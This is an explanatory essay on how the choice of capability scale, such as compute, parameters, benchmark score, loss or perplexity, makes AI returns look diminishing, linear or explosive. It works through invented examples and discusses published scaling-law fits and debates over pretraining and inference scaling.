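# How the choice of capability scale makes returns look diminishing, linear or explosive

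## How a change of scale changes the shape of a returns curve

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to improve as developers spend more on training and running them. A lot of the debate about AI is over what each further improvement brings, which economists call the returns to capability. Returns diminish when each unit of capability adds less than the one before, and they are linear when every unit adds the same amount. Writers on AI often call returns explosive when each unit adds more than the last.

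All of these descriptions assume a unit of capability, but there is no agreed one. Researchers measure capability by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, its number of adjustable parameters, the percentage of test questions it answers correctly, or something like IQ points. Any such measure is a capability scale. Two scales can rank systems in the same order but space them so differently that returns diminish on one and explode on the other, without either scale being wrong. Machine learning is especially prone to this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, usually without requiring the size of the gaps between scores to mean anything in particular.

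### From resources to capability to outcome

A developer uses resources, chiefly raw compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model), to produce a model with some level of capability. People then use the model to pursue an outcome, such as revenue, games won or research done. Capability is therefore the output of training and the input to the model's use.

Write *C* for compute, *q* for capability on whatever scale someone has chosen, and *V* for the outcome. The capability curve, *q* = *g*(*C*), gives the capability that a quantity of compute buys. A separate curve, *V* = *h*(*C*), gives the outcome that the same compute buys in the end. If more compute always means a higher *q*, the capability curve also runs backwards: *g*⁻¹(*q*) is the compute behind a model of capability *q*. Feeding that into *h* gives the returns curve, the outcome as a function of capability:

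*V* = *h*(*g*⁻¹(*q*)).

Suppose we replace *q* with its square, its logarithm, or any other number that keeps the systems in the same order but changes the distances between them. This is called a monotonic transformation, or relabelling for short. The capability curve changes because the same compute now corresponds to a different number. The returns curve changes in the opposite direction, and the two changes cancel. The function *h* stays the same because neither the electricity bill nor the revenue depends on how we number the models.

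A line of calculus makes the cancelling visible. Let *f* stand for the returns curve, so that *V* = *f*(*q*). The second derivative of a curve measures its bend, negative where returns diminish and positive where they increase, and the chain rule gives

*h*″(*C*) = *f*″(*q*) · *g*′(*C*)² + *f*′(*q*) · *g*″(*C*).

The left side depends only on the relationship between compute and outcomes. On the right, one term contains the curvature of the returns curve and the other contains the curvature of the capability curve. Relabelling the capability scale moves curvature between these two terms but cannot change their sum.

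A change of capability scale can give a returns curve any increasing shape. If the scale is the outcome itself, returns to capability are linear by definition. If it is the logarithm of the outcome, returns are exponential, and if it is the square of the outcome, they diminish. A statement such as "returns to capability are linear" therefore has content only if the scale is fixed by something other than the outcome.

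### Four models on four scales

An invented data set shows how much the readings can differ. Four models use 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units of compute and yield outcomes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the outcome is always the square root of compute.

Parameter count is another way to measure the size of the same models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. If a developer enlarges the model and the data in equal proportion, the parameter count therefore grows as the square root of compute. With the smallest model's parameter count set to 1, the four models have sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

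Log compute counts factors of ten: 0, 2, 4 and 6. The benchmark score, the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in log compute, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat near the top. The one used here is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.15 × (log₁₀ *C* − 3))),

which gives about 3%, 24%, 76% and 97%. The table divides the outcome gained at each step by the number of units that the step covers on each scale.

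| Capability scale | Values for models 1 to 4 | Gain per unit, model 1 to 2 | Gain per unit, model 2 to 3 | Gain per unit, model 3 to 4 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1; 100; 10,000; 1,000,000 | 0.091 | 0.0091 | 0.00091 | Diminishing |
| Parameters | 1; 10; 100; 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Linear |
| Log compute | 0; 2; 4; 6 | 4.5 | 45 | 450 | Explosive |
| Benchmark score (points) | 3; 24; 76; 97 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 43 | Explosive |

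The same four models support both a sceptical and an enthusiastic reading, and both are correct. In the top row, a unit of compute brought a hundred times less on the way to model 4 than on the way to model 2. In the bottom row, the last 21 points on the benchmark brought a hundred times more than the first 21.

In the benchmark row of this example, the outcome is proportional to the odds of a correct answer, *V* ≈ 31.6 × score / (1 − score), so the curve rises without limit as the score nears 100%. A chart with score on the horizontal axis therefore makes infinite outcomes look only a few points away. The compute needed to gain those points also grows without limit, so the curve has no vertical asymptote when outcomes are plotted against compute.

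The choice of scale also affects claims about the speed of progress. If the developer had raised compute tenfold every year, the models would have appeared two years apart. Over those six years, log compute would have risen in a straight line, the parameter count would have multiplied by about 3.2 a year, and the benchmark score would have risen slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. The same history could be described as "steady", "exponential" or "hitting a wall".

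### Which distances mean something

Psychologists had this dispute long before AI researchers did. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* with a classification that is still in common use. It sorts scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose.

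On an ordinal scale only the order counts, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. The hardness of minerals is the classic example. Stevens also classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, adding that they are meant to approximate interval scales. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, and the only allowed changes are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning, and the only allowed change is multiplying by a constant. Under Stevens's test, numbers that serve just as well after being squared or cubed do not form an interval scale.

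Whether a scale is ratio or ordinal depends on what it is supposed to measure. Compute is a ratio scale of arithmetic operations, but it is only an ordinal scale of capability unless someone shows that the millionth operation improves a model as much as the tenth did. A benchmark score is likewise a ratio scale of correct answers, so 40% is twice 20%, but few people care about correct answers on that particular test for their own sake. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* compares such scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some regions of ability and compresses others, depending on which tasks the designers included. Its example is FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that then numbered 300. A 20-point jump might reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill, or it might mean that a model had learned one trick that solved 60 similar problems.

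Test design can change the returns curve even when the invented models and their usefulness stay the same. Suppose the benchmark has harder questions, so that model 4 gets half of them right and the S-curve keeps its shape but sits three factors of ten further along. The scores become 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50%. The gain in outcome per point is now about 10, then 11, then 22. It roughly doubles between the first step and the last, whereas it rose a hundredfold on the old questions.

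Such numbers can still be useful. Stevens saw no benefit in banning averages and standard deviations on ordinal data, because researchers often get fruitful results from them. The error grows as the steps become more unequal. The essay on the Y-axis problem is less critical of direct estimates of real quantities, such as how much faster people finish a job with AI help. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds no good interval scale of AI capability among the measures now in use.

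### Elasticities, power laws and logarithmic axes

A common way to avoid choosing a unit is to work in percentages. The elasticity of an outcome with respect to an input is the percentage change in the outcome for a one per cent change in the input. In the four-model example the elasticity is one half throughout the range, so one per cent more compute gives about half a per cent more outcome. A relation with constant elasticity is a power law, *V* = *kC*ᵃ, where the exponent *a* is the elasticity. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor then always multiplies the outcome by a fixed factor. In this example, a hundred times the compute gives ten times the outcome.

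Elasticities multiply along the chain from compute to capability to outcome, so if a change of capability scale lowers the first elasticity, it raises the second. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by a language model's loss, which is its prediction error. In the scaling results it examines, accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.05, so doubling the compute raises accuracy by only about 3.5%. Suppose an outcome grew as the square root of compute, as in the invented example, while accuracy grew with that exponent of 0.05. The elasticity of the outcome with respect to accuracy would have to be 10, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A buyer who measured capability by accuracy would see a capability curve that flattens quickly and a returns curve that rises steeply, but would pay the same for a given outcome as a buyer who used any other scale.

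Percentages need a true zero. Between models 2 and 3, log compute goes from 2 to 4 and seems to double. If the unit of compute were a hundred times smaller, every log value would be two higher and the same step would go from 4 to 6, a rise of 50%, so the doubling depends on the choice of unit. Stevens allowed logarithms only of quantities on a ratio scale. Compute is on a ratio scale, but its logarithm has an arbitrary zero and is at best on an interval scale.

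Logarithmic axes also change the shape of a returns curve, and a reader who misses the tick marks can mistake that shape for a property of the returns themselves. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the elasticity, and the four models lie on a line of slope one half. When only the compute axis is logarithmic, the same points form a curve that gets steeper. When both axes are linear, the curve flattens as compute increases.

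The shape of an S-curve also depends on the axis. The logistic curve in the example is symmetrical in log compute, but in raw compute it has no slow start and rises ever more slowly from the beginning. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this contrast to argue for the log scale. It accepts that any two measures related by an increasing function are equally valid, but argues that one can be more informative. Success rates on different tests follow symmetrical curves of roughly similar width on a log axis, while on a raw axis the curves are lopsided and their widths grow with the amount of compute. The post also equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with roughly 50 IQ points, though it acknowledges that the basis for this is rough. Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer one description of test results over another, but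 it doesn't establish whether equal steps on the simpler scale are worth equal amounts to anybody, which is what we need to know to judge returns.

### Effective compute

Raw compute can't even rank models reliably once algorithms improve, because a later model may do better with fewer operations. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues count an algorithm as twice as good if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. From more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a model trained two years after another on half the raw compute would have four times the effective compute. Switching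 from raw to effective compute can therefore reverse the order of two models, so it is more than a relabelling. Fogelson and colleagues study what developers can afford, so they also include a multiplier for the falling price of hardware.

The concept assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, and a better division of compute between parameters and data. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on which old algorithm serves as the reference.

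The shape of the returns curve changes again if savings grow with scale. Suppose the savings factor for the four invented models rises from 1 to 2.5, 6.3 and 15.8, in proportion to compute to the power 0.2. Effective compute then grows as *C* to the power 1.2, and the elasticity of the outcome with respect to effective compute drops from 0.5 to about 0.42, even though each model's actual compute and outcome are unchanged.

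*GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, lists further weaknesses of effective compute. Some computation has to happen in sequence, and more chips cannot replace it. Algorithmic progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. *GATE* still uses the concept, partly because the major AI laboratories plan with it. That seems reasonable for comparing models of similar size and date, but an exponent estimated over many factors of ten in effective compute also reflects any changes in the savings factor over that range.

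### Straight lines beyond the data

Changing the scale only relabels existing models, but it changes the forecast when a straight line is extended beyond them, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an openly speculative essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how far above the best human professionals AI systems would be after six further tenfold increases in effective compute. It tries two rules. Under the first, each tenfold increase improves a system's rank in a profession twentyfold, alongside gains in speed and in the number of copies. Under the second, each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations of human ability instead.

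If ability follows a bell curve, rank and standard deviations can be converted into each other within the human range. In a profession of two million people, the median person ranks millionth, someone one standard deviation higher ranks about 300,000th, and people two, three and four standard deviations above the median rank about 50,000th, 2,700th and 63rd. Each additional standard deviation improves rank by a larger factor than the last, from about 3 for the first to about 43 for the fourth, so the rank rule and the standard-deviation rule cannot both hold. After six tenfold increases, the rank rule gives a system as good as the best practitioner from a million Earths, which on a bell curve is a little over seven standard deviations above the median. The standard-deviation rule gives a system about eleven standard deviations above it.

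Redwood Research generally prefers standard deviations but allows that rank may fit better around the level of top humans. Its evidence comes from exam results and game-playing programs, and its error bars on the figure of 1.2 are very wide. The disagreement is an empirical one about which quantity, if any, keeps rising by equal steps. Data from inside the range only loosely constrain the answer.

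### Relabelling the outcome

So far the outcome has kept its own units. Relabeling the outcome changes *h* itself, and no change in the capability curve cancels the effect. If the outcomes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are revenue, their logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Revenue was explosive in log compute and linear in parameters, but log revenue is linear in log compute and diminishing in parameters.

Whether such a change is legitimate depends on what people want. A shareholder wants money, so a shareholder's returns are best measured in money rather than its logarithm. The logarithm makes sense for someone who thinks that every doubling of income does a household the same amount of good. Fogelson and colleagues use "utility function" for any function that measures how much a gain in capability matters for some real-world aim, and they stress that such a function may be highly non-linear.

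A test score can also serve as the outcome. A user who needs correct answers to one fixed set of questions gets 3%, 24%, 76% and 97% of them from the four invented models, and can never get more than 100%, however much compute is added. Another user may care how rare errors are, and count the factors of ten by which the error rate has fallen below 1. That count is near zero for model 1 and 1.5 for model 4, then rises by close to one with every further hundredfold increase in compute, without an upper limit. Which measure to use depends on what the model is for. Fogelson and colleagues found that many common metrics with an upper limit have a close counterpart without one.

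### What relabelling capability leaves alone

Relabelling capability while holding the outcome fixed keeps the systems in the same order, because a relabelling is by definition a change of scale that preserves order. Model 3 ranks above model 2 whether we measure capability in operations, parameters, factors of ten or test points.

Changing the capability scale also leaves the resources needed for a given outcome unchanged. In the example, an outcome of 500 takes 250,000 units of compute, whatever capability score the model is given. Each extra unit of outcome still takes 11 units of compute between models 1 and 2, 110 between models 2 and 3, and 1,100 between models 3 and 4. A buyer willing to use up to 500 units of compute for an extra unit of outcome should therefore choose model 3 from the four, even if a chart shows explosive returns to benchmark points.

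Changing the capability scale also doesn't change the best outcome a developer can achieve. A developer with a million units of compute can reach an outcome of at most 1,000 on any scale. If the outcome has a ceiling, as the share of games won does, that ceiling is also the same on every scale.

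## Prediction error and training compute

The best-understood relation between compute and capability in real language models uses prediction error as the capability scale. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Training lowers the average loss.

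A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 6, a model gives the correct token a geometric-mean probability of about 0.25%, and at a loss of 3, about 5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They then plotted the loss on unseen text against compute, dataset size and parameter count in turn, in each case with enough of the other resources that these did not hold the model back. All three relations were power laws. With *C* for compute, *D* for tokens of data and *N* for parameters, the loss was proportional to

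*C*^(−0.050), *D*^(−0.095) and *N*^(−0.076).

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by 3.4%, doubling the data by 6.4% and doubling the parameters by 5.1%. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute is divided among a larger model, larger batches and slightly longer training. Kaplan and colleagues described the returns to scale as diminishing, and textbook-style accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still interpret the exponents that way.

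### A straight line with any slope

The charts in the 2020 paper look more encouraging than those percentages because both axes are logarithmic. Each chart shows the loss falling along a straight line with no sign of flattening, but any power law is straight on such axes, because log(loss) equals a constant minus the exponent times log *C*. An exponent of 0.5 or 2 would also give a straight line. The exponent affects only the slope, and the slope a reader sees also depends on how far the chart's designer stretched each axis.

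The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay Forethought released in January 2025. The charts' horizontal axes span many orders of magnitude and their vertical axes only about half of one, yet each line runs from corner to corner. If an order of magnitude took up the same length on both axes, the compute line would fall one unit for every twenty across, an angle of less than three degrees.

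### Compute as the twentieth power of accuracy

Ord then inverted the exponents to show how fast each input has to grow with accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss. Compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as roughly the 11th power and parameters as the 13th. On the first chart, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 required a millionfold increase in compute, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). The fitted formula gives losses of 5.95 and 2.98 at those two points, which supports this reading of the chart.

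He compared this with computer science, where researchers often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, and intractable if they grow exponentially. The powers in tractable problems rarely exceed 3, so a 20th power looks very bad by comparison.

That comparison depends on the scale more than Ord acknowledges. A problem's size, such as the number of cities on a salesman's route, has a natural unit, whereas "accuracy" here is a label that Ord chose. Measuring quality by minus the logarithm of the loss would make compute grow exponentially with quality, which sounds even worse, while measuring it by one divided by the 20th power of the loss would make the relation linear.

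### The same step in perplexity

Language researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 cuts perplexity from about 403 to 20.

Perplexity also depends on whether the model has to guess a character, a token or a word. In the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens and a token averaged 4.3 characters. Converting the two losses to other units gives the following figures.

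| Scale | Smaller run | Larger run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 6 | 3 | Halved |
| Accuracy, one divided by loss | 0.17 | 0.33 | Doubled |
| Perplexity per word | 4,400 | 67 | 67 times lower |
| Perplexity per token | 403 | 20 | 20 times lower |
| Perplexity per character | 4.0 | 2.0 | Halved |

Every row compares the same two runs, the second using a million times as much compute as the first. A writer can make scaling look powerful by reporting a 67-fold improvement or weak by reporting a halving.

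Returns still diminish when measured in perplexity. Under the 2020 formula, halving perplexity per token from 403 takes about 12 times the compute, while halving it from 40 takes about 64 times. But perplexity makes the gain from a million times the compute look less negligible, since the larger model gives the right token about twenty times the probability.

### A floor under the loss

No amount of compute can bring the loss on human writing to zero, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues has no lower limit above zero, but they acknowledged that it would have to level off. They estimated a rough floor of 1.7 nats per token from the point where their laws for compute and data would contradict each other, and called the figure highly uncertain. They also suggested that the distance from this floor would be a more meaningful measure than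 the loss itself, and that even a small fall in this distance might bring a large gain in quality.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into their formula. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

The first term represents the unpredictability of the text, the second is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which a better model could remove.

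When a developer splits a fixed compute budget optimally between parameters and data, both penalties shrink at the same rate. The reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −0.154, where 0.154 is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times as much compute, the figure Fogelson and colleagues give. If quality is defined as one divided by the reducible loss, the compute required grows as about the 6.5th power of quality.

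### From a million to ninety

Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in training compute, while halving the reducible loss takes a 90-fold increase. The two figures come from different fits as well as different choices of zero, so the choice of zero may not explain the whole gap. Applying each fit to both halvings separates the two influences, if we treat the losses in the two studies as comparable.

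| Step | Compute needed, fit of Kaplan and colleagues | Compute needed, fit of Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss halved, from 6 to 3 | 1,050,000 times | 2,300 times |
| Reducible loss halved, total loss from 6 to 3.85 | 7,300 times | 90 times |

Moving the zero from 0 to 1.69 reduces the compute requirement by a factor of about 140 under the older fit, but only 26 under the newer one. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of zero accounts for between a third and just over half of the contrast, depending on whether we change the zero or the fit first. The difference between the fits accounts for the rest.

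These figures are rough because the two teams used different texts and cut them into tokens differently, so a loss of 3 does not mean quite the same thing in both studies. The right-hand column also extends the formula beyond its data, because it uses a loss of 6 and the colour scale on the 2022 paper's chart of its runs only covers 2 to 5.

The two influences also interact. If the loss has a floor, the exponent in a formula without one depends on the range of losses the data cover. Under the 2022 formula, the elasticity of total loss with respect to compute is about −0.11 at a loss of 6, −0.07 at a loss of 3 and −0.05 at a loss of 2.5, so no single straight line fits that whole range.

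Training methods also differed. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the earlier team used one learning-rate schedule for all its models, which made training on less data look worse than it was. The earlier team advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend growing both in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each.

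The two formulas give similar forecasts at first. Starting from a loss of 3, a 90-fold increase in compute reduces the loss to 2.40 under the older formula and 2.35 under the newer one. A second 90-fold increase reduces it to 1.91 and 2.02, respectively. After a third, the older formula gives 1.53, which is below the newer formula's floor.

Ord saw the 2022 results as even less encouraging, because that paper's curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, so improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. That is correct for the total loss, but a constant floor, representing the unpredictable part of language, produces this kind of bend, and subtracting the floor makes such a curve straight again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the straight line as a property of the loss above the floor, and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope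 can vary between settings. Whether the bend means that scaling is getting worse depends on whether anyone should have expected the floor to shrink.

The floor is an estimate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the 2022 formula to 240 data points, which they recovered from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Their fit gives a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90.

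The two fits disagree more as the total loss approaches the irreducible loss. Lowering the total loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 13 times the compute under the original fit and about 85 times under the new one. Reducible loss is therefore a sensible scale only to the extent that we know the irreducible loss.

### Progress per year and progress per operation

Ord found progress per year impressive but progress per unit of resources poor, and he did not conclude that scaling had failed. He cited estimates that each year developers quadrupled training compute and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year.

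At that pace, total loss would halve in about five and a half years under the 2020 formula, while raw compute grew about 2,300-fold. Under the 2022 formula, reducible loss would halve in less than two years, while raw compute grew about 12-fold.

Plotting progress against years instead of compute also changes the scale. When compute grows by a fixed factor every year, a chart of progress over time has the same shape as a chart of progress against log compute. It can show steady progress for as long as developers keep multiplying their budgets, but an investor can't tell from it whether the next increase is worth paying for.

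Ord suggested that the leading laboratories were enthusiastic because they had room to spend more. A big company could afford a budget thousands of times larger than that of any earlier experiment, and the possible benefits included replacing a large part of human labour. He also acknowledged that revenue might rise much faster than technical measures of quality.

### Loss is not the outcome

The most direct reply to the argument from loss is that returns can diminish in loss without diminishing in capability, which is what users value. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, and that researchers still had to check whether lower loss led to better results on useful tasks.

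According to Ord, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and each brought a noticeable leap. A 70-fold increase in compute lowers loss by 19% under the 2020 formula and reducible loss by 48% under the 2022 formula. A reader could not have predicted from either percentage how much better the models' text would be.

The 2022 paper provides a cleaner comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on more than four times as much text. Its loss per byte was 3.5% lower than Gopher's on a sample of web pages, and 2 to 8% lower on most of the other kinds of text tested. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% correct, over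 7 points more than Gopher. A reduction of a few per cent in loss can therefore accompany a difference that users would notice, although test scores have a scale problem of their own.

Fogelson and colleagues describe one way that small reductions in error could matter a great deal. If a task consists of many independent steps and fails when any step fails, a system with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate raises that length to 138 steps. If errors per step are proportional to the reducible loss, each halving of the reducible loss doubles the length of task the system can manage.

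This supports the reply only in part. Doubling the length of a task still takes about 90 times the compute in this model, so task length rises as compute to the power 0.154 and returns to raw compute still diminish. For the value of the work to grow in proportion to compute, a task twice as long would have to be worth about 90 times as much. That may hold for some kinds of work, such as a project that is worthless until it is finished, but the loss curve can't show whether it does. The reply is right that a flattening loss curve doesn't imply flattening usefulness, but the returns to compute remain unknown until someone measures the outcome.

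### When operations become cheaper

The scaling laws relate loss to a number of operations, but the resources needed for each operation change. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that the compute in these laws is best read as "logical compute", the abstract work of training a model, expressed in a standard reference form. This is distinct from the electricity, chips and time needed to carry out that work. In Lu's notation, the energy used equals the logical compute divided by an efficiency, which combines the gains from better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, leaner model designs and better software.

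Effective compute counts savings from better algorithms as extra compute. Lu keeps these savings separate, so the scaling law stays fixed and better engineering reduces the resources needed to move along it. Diminishing returns then appear as a growing need for efficiency gains. Without using more energy, halving the reducible loss takes about 6.5 doublings of efficiency under the 2022 formula, and halving the total loss takes 20 under the 2020 formula.

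Lu also works out what happens over time if a developer has the same physical resources every year. With *r* doublings of efficiency a year, the share of the initial reducible loss that remains after *t* years is

(1 + (2^(*rt*) − 1) / (*r* ln 2))^(−κ),

where κ is the compute exponent. For *r* he offers several historical rates. One is a doubling every 16 months, from a study of image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019. Another, from the falling price of running language models, is about four doublings a year, and Lu warns that the two rates are not directly comparable.

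At the slower rate, and with his illustrative exponent of 0.063, ten years of constant resources would remove 31% of the reducible loss, compared with 14% without any efficiency gains. With the exponent of 0.154 from the 2022 formula, they would remove 59% with those gains and 31% without them. The choice of exponent therefore affects the result about as much as the efficiency gains do.

The title of Lu's paper claims more than its mathematics supports. Developers have also moved along the curve by spending more, and Lu accepts that larger clusters and power budgets can contribute. Efficiency doublings are strictly required only if budgets stop growing.

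Lu and Ord agree that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss without improving the exponent. The evidence in the previous section that some algorithmic savings grow with scale suggests otherwise. Fogelson and colleagues treat such savings as a rise in the exponent. If so, an exponent from 2020 understates how much later compute can reduce loss.

### Whether gains from pretraining have slowed

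The laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict general text. In February 2026, Ord clarified in a forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), that by scaling he meant adding chips to get more practically useful capabilities. He thought scaling was "running out of steam" for pretraining, partly because high-quality text was running short. He expected the same to happen soon for reinforcement learning, which trains models on tasks with checkable answers, and for spending more compute each time a model runs.

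He took no position on whether the scaling laws would continue to hold, because the practical gains could fade even if they did. His rough guess was that scaling would become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. He expected a noticeable slowdown to begin in 2027 rather than 2026, but left open the possibility that a new way of using compute might take over.

Ord offered this judgement without new measurements of loss, and Lu's paper fits no new curve. The question also covers three different possibilities. The loss might fall more slowly than the formula predicts, which would mean the law had broken down. It might follow the formula and still fall by fewer nats for each added unit of compute, as it always has. Or it might follow the formula while each further nat of reduction became less useful.

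Telling these apart would require the losses of recent large training runs, measured on the same text, and results on useful tasks from models that had only been pretrained. Overall scores of finished products aren't enough, because reinforcement learning and longer running times also raise them. As of early 2026, the case for a slowdown in pretraining rested on the shortage of text and the rising cost of each step, which are reasons to expect a slowdown rather than observations of one.

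## Benchmark scores and the logarithmic compute axis

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts that started a long argument about what the new models cost. Both plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering, called inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. The points rise in nearly straight lines, and OpenAI's caption describes the improvement as smooth.

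### The cost of a straight line

Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many people had misread these lines. Readers are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise at a constant rate. ARC Prize interpreted the chart the same way in *OpenAI o1 results*.

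Ord later estimated that a hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each factor of ten. At that rate, each extra point requires increasing compute by about 8%. If a score of 20% takes one unit of compute, going from 20% to 21% takes another 0.08 units, while going from 79% to 80% takes another 7.4.

Ord called this a disappointing logarithmic return, and noted that computer scientists usually consider a problem intractable if the resources it needs grow exponentially. That verdict depends on measuring progress in percentage points. Raising a score from 20% to 80% changes the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold improvement. If the points lie on a logistic curve, the odds grow as compute to the power 0.6. The compute needed then grows as the odds to the power 1.7, which is polynomial and so counts as tractable. Between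 20% and 80%, the logistic curve and the straight line never differ by more than two points, so we can't tell from the chart which one is right.

### Repeated sampling

Brute force, meaning repeated attempts at the same problem, also typically takes exponentially more compute for equal gains. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

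Ord pointed out that these curves also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. This is partly because the problems in the tests differ enormously in difficulty. If every problem were equally hard, with a chance *s* of success per attempt, coverage after *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, and a model that started at 15.9% would exceed 56% on its fifth attempt. It took up to 250 attempts because the early ones solve the easy problems, and the rest may need hundreds of tries. If a benchmark contained equally many problems for every factor of ten in difficulty, coverage would rise along a nearly straight line on this axis. The slope therefore depends on which problems the designers chose as well as on the model.

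For this reason, Ord could not tell from the chart whether o1 did better than brute force. He guessed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI would probably not have needed so long to develop it.

Costs that grow exponentially can still be low over the range that matters. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the user has to be able to recognise a correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for software. On a set of mathematics problems without such a check, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems that a small Llama model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share solved using the best automatic method for picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

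### Reinforcement learning and inference

In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that OpenAI's line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as its line for inference. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took o1 from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase, compared with a hundredfold for inference. A chart from the launch of o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

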